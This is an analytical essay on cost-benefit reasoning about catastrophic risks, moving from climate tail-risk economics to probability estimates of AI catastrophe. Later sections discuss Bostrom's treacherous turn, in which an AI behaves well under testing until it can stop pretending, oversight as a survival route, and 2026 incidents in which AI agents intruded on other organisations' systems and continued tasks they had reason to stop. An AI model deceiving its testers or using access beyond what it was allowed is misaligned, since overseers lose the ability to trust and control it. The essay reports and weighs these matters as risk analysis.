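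William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, thought the theorem relied on very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If avoiding zero consumption were worth any amount of money, we would have to pay the $10 trillion whether the chance of an impact was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Societies don't behave like this. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, a summary of his argument, mentions that the American government was spending only $4 million a year on tracking asteroids.

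Nordhaus also doubted that the tails were fat enough. He measured how quickly economic disasters became rarer as they got worse, using falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates implied that the theorem would usually require a risk aversion of about 4 or more, which he thought was higher than people normally show. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because economists who study financial markets often use values from 2 to 5, and Nordhaus's estimates from the very worst disasters would lower the requirement to about 3.3. A country whose economy collapses can also get help from other countries, and that help would not be available in a global catastrophe.

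His most damaging objection is that the theorem proves too much. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he lists other disasters it might apply to, including rogue weeds, alien invaders and enslavement by robots. If we accepted the theorem, he writes, we would probably "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Ng later used the same reductio.

Weitzman replied that almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, and that climate change worried him because the probability of disaster fell so slowly as the disasters got worse. He also argued that we shouldn't ignore the theorem for climate change just because it might apply to a few other hazards.

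That is fair, but it doesn't explain why we should worry about the climate more than about aliens. In Weitzman's model, the less we know, the fatter the tail, and we know much less about aliens. His real reasons for singling out climate change were physical. For example, carbon dioxide had stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years, but by 2009 it had reached 385. Without evidence like this, if we relied on the theorem alone, we would worry most about whichever hazard we understood least.

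The two economists' final positions were closer than their dispute suggests. Weitzman thought people should decide case by case how much the theorem matters, and Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when to rely on cost-benefit analysis.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even if we could calculate the costs and benefits of preventing each catastrophe, we couldn't simply prevent every one whose benefits exceeded its costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show why with an example. Two catastrophes will happen in the future unless society averts them, and each will cut consumption in half. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Considered separately, each is worth averting, because society would be willing to give up as much as 40% of consumption to avert it.

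Martin and Pindyck assume a risk aversion of 2. They measure welfare as minus the sum of 1 / consumption in each of the two periods, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 25% | −5.00 |
| One | 65% | 32.5% | −4.62 |
| Both | 42% | 42% | −4.73 |

Averting both catastrophes is better than averting neither, but averting only one is best. Paying to avert the first makes society poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts more.

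Choosing the best project and then deciding whether to add more doesn't always work either. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half, while averting each of two others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better than averting only the first, but the best plan is to avert the two cheaper ones and leave the first unaverted.

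Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven real hazards, using figures they describe as rough. With a risk aversion of 2, they found that society should act against a major pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not against earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With a risk aversion of 4, it should also act against a climate catastrophe, but no longer against bioterrorism or storms. The choice therefore depends on society's attitude to risk as well as on facts about the hazards.

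One of their results is that society should never pay to avert a catastrophe if doing so costs more than it is worth when considered alone, whatever else society is doing. This rules out some projects quickly, but a project that passes the test may still not be worth paying for.

These complications matter only when the costs are large compared with the economy, or when there are very many small ones. A $1 million study and the $10 billion programme it might lead to are both small enough to judge separately. But if a study might lead to a programme costing a fifth of the world's consumption, the study's value would depend on which other catastrophes society was already paying to avert.

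### When to stop

If a study finds nothing, another may still be worth paying for. In the example of the $10 trillion disaster, suppose that each study has a 10% chance of missing a real danger and never raises a false alarm. The first study is worth about $810 million. If it finds nothing, the chance that the hazard is dangerous falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000, and a second study is worth about $82 million. After two studies that find nothing, a third is worth about $8 million. After three, a fourth is worth about $800,000, which is less than it costs.

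This assumes that the studies fail independently. If the first three all relied on the same theory, a fourth based on a different one might be worth more than $1 million. New evidence could also justify another study.

Researchers can also study a danger for too long. If the first study finds a 1% probability of disaster, further research would have to lower that estimate below 0.1% to show that the programme was not worth its cost. If the 1% is spread evenly over the next ten years, each year of delay adds $10 billion to the expected loss, as much as the whole programme costs. Weitzman pointed out that the opposite mistake could also be expensive, because society might invest heavily in clean energy that proved partly unnecessary and be unable to recover the money.

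Nordhaus has a useful test for when to stop looking at ever rarer events. Suppose a city plans for a once-in-100-years earthquake and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. It can repeat the analysis for a once-in-1,000-years earthquake, then a once-in-10,000-years one. Often the distance hardly changes, and the city can stop there. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the decision depends on the rarest earthquakes, and the city can't safely ignore them.

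He also noticed that extreme events can account for most of the expected loss without affecting what we should do. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, studying them more closely would not help us choose a defence.

### What attention costs

Taking a hazard seriously usually costs more than the price of a study. Some people will worry once they hear that scientists are investigating it. Suppose 100 million people hear about the $1 million study and each would have paid 50 cents to avoid the worry. That adds $50 million to the cost, so the chance of an alarming finding now has to be at least 1 in 1,800, rather than 1 in 90,000, to justify the study. Some people may also change their plans, like the students Ng met who no longer wanted to work on AI. Scientists can reduce these effects by agreeing in advance when to issue a public warning, as astronomers do with their 1% threshold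 for asteroids.

Studies also take experts away from other work. The virologists best able to assess a far-fetched plague are often the ones working on real outbreaks, and a $1 million study budget doesn't include the harm from an outbreak they might otherwise have detected. Martin and Pindyck describe a similar effect with prevention: when society pays to avert many small catastrophes, a large one has to meet a higher standard to be worth averting too.

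The largest cost may come from delaying something useful during the study. Suppose the $10 trillion disaster could only come from a new technology that would bring benefits of $1 billion a year, and a government bans the technology for two years until the scientists report. The ban costs $2 billion in lost benefits, but the expected loss from the disaster before the study was only $1 billion in total, so the ban can't be worth its cost, although the study is. It would be better to let the work continue while the scientists investigate, or to stop only the most worrying parts. The biologists who paused some of their DNA experiments in 1974 gave up much less, because the pause was short and most of their other research could continue.

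## Whether the case for AI catastrophe rests on bare possibility

Pausing AI development would delay far more useful work than the DNA researchers gave up in 1974, so people who want a pause need a stronger case than "it could happen". Ng suggested in his letter that they don't have one. But people who warn about AI make at least three claims: that the chance of catastrophe is not zero, that it is some stated figure such as 10%, and that a particular mechanism makes it likely.

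### "Not zero"

In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer of Google DeepMind, made only the weakest claim. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out ...*, asked her how likely it was that AI would wipe out humanity. "It's not zero," she answered, and said anything beyond that was "just me guessing". Her answer is true, but the risk from Ng's aliens is also not zero.

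Ibrahim didn't ask for much on the grounds that the risk was "not zero". She thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about the danger, and she regretted that people had invested in the internet and social media without properly discussing what might go wrong. But in 2023 she had also signed a statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war, and "not zero" isn't enough to support that. She may have better reasons than the one she gave Fortune, since a person can have good evidence of a danger and still be unwilling to put a number on it.

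### Figures and mechanisms

Many people have estimated the probability of AI "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio's is 20%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's is over 95%. These estimates don't all measure the same outcome, because "doom" can mean that everyone dies or that humans permanently lose control of their future. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

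Putting the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% is a much stronger claim than saying it is not zero, but the estimate isn't evidence. Someone who knew only that AI might kill everyone could still write down 10%.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. The statement gives no probability, but it describes a mechanism that critics can examine. The signers asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

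Nick Bostrom described an older mechanism in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The legal scholar John Danaher sets out its premises in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). The first machine far more intelligent than people might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so the machine need not care about people. Whatever its goal, it would probably benefit from more resources, including those that people need to live. Bostrom concludes that the outcome "could easily" be human extinction.

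Critics dispute all three premises, and "could easily" does not specify a probability. But the premises are reasons to single out AI, and nobody has comparable reasons to worry about a bug in the simulation.

### Is 10% a Pascalian number?

Critics often compare work on AI risk to Pascal's Wager. One reply is that the comparison doesn't fit people who think the chance of extinction is 10%, or even 1%, because these are ordinary probabilities. A 1% chance is slightly higher than the chance of tossing seven heads in a row. Another part of the reply is that people who develop vaccines or batteries don't say their work has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so it is worrying when people who develop AI do.

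If the chance of extinction is 10%, a programme that cut it by a hundredth, to 9.9%, would save 8 million lives in expectation. If the chance is 1%, the same proportional cut would save 800,000. Both figures count only people alive today.

Critics can answer that they had a different Pascalian probability in mind, the small chance that the future will contain an astronomical number of people. Some longtermists rely on that chance when they argue that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else. A high risk of extinction makes it even smaller. If the risk were 10% in every century, humanity would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving for a hundred centuries. Longtermists can avoid this problem by assuming that the risk will fall to almost nothing, which is the time of perils hypothesis again.

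Each side is right about the argument it addresses. The claim that AI risk outweighs every other problem because of the size of the future may well be Pascalian, but the case for protecting people alive today isn't if the risk is anywhere near 1%.

### What experts answer when someone asks

In the best-known survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. In one version of a question, put to respondents in 2023, they asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some people gave very large figures. "Disempowerment" covers futures in which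 people survive, so these are not estimates of extinction alone.

About 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. If those who didn't respond would have put the risk at 1% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be about 3%. That is about a fifth of the published figure, but still far above bare possibility.

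The answers depend heavily on who is asked. When the audience at a public event at Harvard University answered a similar question, the median answer was about 50%. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

AI has also changed a lot since 2023. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed those results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

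The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveyed AI experts more recently, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that they forecast the risk of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. They gave separate answers for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The published summary gives medians but no sample size or response rate.

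| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

At today's population, such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people. Even if AI progress is slow, the median forecast of a 2% chance by 2100 amounts to 16 million expected deaths. The median expert also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave 70%.

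Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports another survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Their answers show how worried they are, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probability estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they write that if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence, and that people should ask the same about AI.

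They see only three ways to support a probability. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. But nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened, and the proposed comparisons, such as the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species, are weak evidence of whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Counting deaths AI has already caused would not help much either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that this would probably give a very low risk, but for today's technology rather than the future technology people fear.

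Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate its probability from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids when combined with past observations. For example, scientists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. But AI risk depends on technical progress and what governments do, and nobody has a reliable theory of either.

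That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph.

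We also can't simply trust the forecasters with the best records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

That goes too far, because about 200,000 forecasts would be enough to expose the habit, not a hundred million. In their example, when the second forecaster says 1%, the true probabilities average 0.5%. About 2,000 of the 200,000 forecasts would be 1% forecasts, and they would produce about 10 events instead of the 20 expected if the forecaster were right. Their other point about track records is stronger, because someone who predicts elections well may have no skill at predicting the end of the world.

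They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then work among others who believe the same. This weakens the argument that we should worry because AI developers are worried.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, but only in ways that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, arguing that a democratic government must be able to justify limits on freedom to the people affected and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough to do so.

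### How good is the objection?

An unreliable estimate could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor set underestimates aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who call for restrictions. But they also predict that restrictions on AI would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. One reader of the essay objected that nobody can be confident about this if the risk is as hard to estimate as they say. The reader also asked why governments shouldn't also choose policies that would help if the risk turned out to be high.

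Their standard would also rule out some sensible precautions. Nobody can calculate the probability that mirror bacteria would cause a disaster, but there is still a good case for not making them. So a government can sometimes justify a restriction without a reliable probability. Costly restrictions are harder to justify this way, and a halt to AI development would be very costly.

A rough estimate could be enough if it were far from the point where the decision changes. For example, a restriction that did as much harm as a million deaths but was certain to prevent extinction by AI would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction was above about 1 in 8,000. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% is about 30 times as high, so they could have exaggerated the risk by a factor of 20 without changing the decision. But Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that nobody knows whether the error is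 a factor of 20 or 2,000, and no restriction is certain to work.

Another reader raised the problem that a forecast for AI already includes a guess about what people will do to make it safe, which better forecasts would not solve. For example, if we expected to deflect every dangerous asteroid, we would put the chance of an impact near zero, but that would be no reason to stop deflecting them. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how the risk would differ with and without it, and it can't work that out from a single figure for the chance of doom.

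### RAND's scenarios

Vermeer's team at RAND avoided the question of probability and asked how an AI could kill everyone. They thought killing everyone would be very hard. Even a plague that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 800,000 people alive.

Naming three routes to extinction is better than saying "it could happen", because critics can examine nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate one at a time. But when the team declines to rule out extinction, it is still only claiming that extinction is possible. There may also be other routes, and an AI that permanently took control of the world, or killed a tenth of its people, would be a catastrophe without coming close to causing extinction.

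### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other side. They ask how humanity could survive, and find four main ways:

- *Technical plateau*: scientists never manage to build an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would lead to one.
- *Alignment*: such AIs exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
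- *Oversight*: some of them do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To find the probability of that, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. They give several examples of what different people might believe:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
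|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable because every survival story has serious problems. AI has improved quickly, and large numbers of human-level AIs might be dangerous even if none was superintelligent. A ban would need the cooperation of rival countries and companies that all hope to profit from AI. AIs may compete with people for resources and resist human control. People who oversee AIs make mistakes, which add up over time. They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5%.

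That figure covers the next few thousand years, and "destroyed" includes a drastic, lasting fall in population or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The length of the period matters a lot. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years.

Asking for survival stories also moves the burden of proof to people who think humanity is safe. On its own, this would revive the mere possibility argument. We could list four ways to survive Ng's aliens: they don't exist, they can't reach us, they don't want to hurt us, or we can defend ourselves. If we gave each a 50% chance, the aliens would have a 6.25% chance of destroying us. But we have no basis for the 50% figures, since nobody has evidence that dangerous aliens exist. Dividing the question into parts helps only if we know something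 about each part.

Cappelen and colleagues' case doesn't rest on bare possibility, because we do know something about AI. Companies are spending heavily to make it more capable, and researchers can test how well their methods of alignment and oversight work. The percentages are still judgments, though, and differences between them multiply. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ only by a factor of nine on each of the four stories.

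### Danaher's dilemma

Danaher argues that the debate has too low a standard for which possibilities to take seriously. His example is Bostrom's objection to testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom says that an AI with harmful goals might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, which he calls a *treacherous turn*.

Danaher compares this reply to a defence of belief in God. Critics of religion say that some suffering seems pointless, so it probably is pointless, and a good and all-powerful God would not allow it. *Sceptical theists* answer that God may have reasons that humans cannot understand. Their opponents object that this answer would leave us unsure whether to help an injured child, because for all we know the suffering serves a greater good. In both debates, one side appeals to a superior mind to argue that things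 may not be as they seem.

Danaher sees two possible conclusions if good behaviour can never show that an AI is safe. One is that something may be wrong with the argument, because it seems to lead to absurd fears. An AI might also hide how intelligent it is, so any existing system could already be plotting against us. Danaher's examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM computer that won a television quiz. He suggests that the argument's fault is an "absurdly low modal standard", which gives great weight to scenarios that are merely possible.

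The other conclusion is that we should be even more alarmed than Bostrom. If we can't judge the intentions of a superior mind, we should stop all AI research and hope that none of our machines is already deceiving us. Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions.

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a new AI has harmful goals, and that a safe AI would always pass our test. If a harmful AI would fail half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If a harmful AI would always pass, the chance stays at 10%. So at worst, the possibility of a treacherous turn makes the test useless and leaves our estimate unchanged. For Watson, the starting estimate was tiny because engineers knew how they had built it and how little it could do, but it might not be tiny for a much more capable system. We need evidence about the system to set that estimate, and the possibility of deception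 doesn't provide any.

### When models broke into real systems

By October 2026 there was more evidence. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems over the previous several months.

These incidents show that AI agents can get into systems where they don't belong, even when a leading developer is running them. But how worrying an intrusion is depends partly on how it happened.

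These incidents show that advanced models can break into real systems, that a leading developer can fail to contain them, and that a model may continue a task when it has good reason to stop. The models were doing the kind of task their testers had set and didn't hide what they were doing, so none of this was a treacherous turn.

How much this should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. A person who thinks AI will escape human control would expect incidents like these, but so would a person who thinks AI is ordinary, unreliable software. Suppose the incidents were three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who gave catastrophe a 1% chance should then raise that to about 3%, and someone who gave it 10% should raise that to 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about AI and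 extinction. There is more evidence now, although people can still disagree about how strongly it points either way.

Several steps from these incidents to a catastrophe still rest on argument. A single intrusion can be an accident, but a takeover would probably require an AI to pursue a harmful goal consistently, over a long period and against people's wishes. The AI would also have to keep control of enough computers, money or weapons after people had noticed and tried to stop it, which is much harder than breaking into a system. To cause extinction, it would also have to overcome the difficulties that RAND's team found.

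People would also have to fail to respond to earlier warnings. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban, but point out that people often blame them on human error or fixable faults. The first responses to the 2026 incidents were mixed. Some industry leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, while the Trump administration rejected a slowdown.
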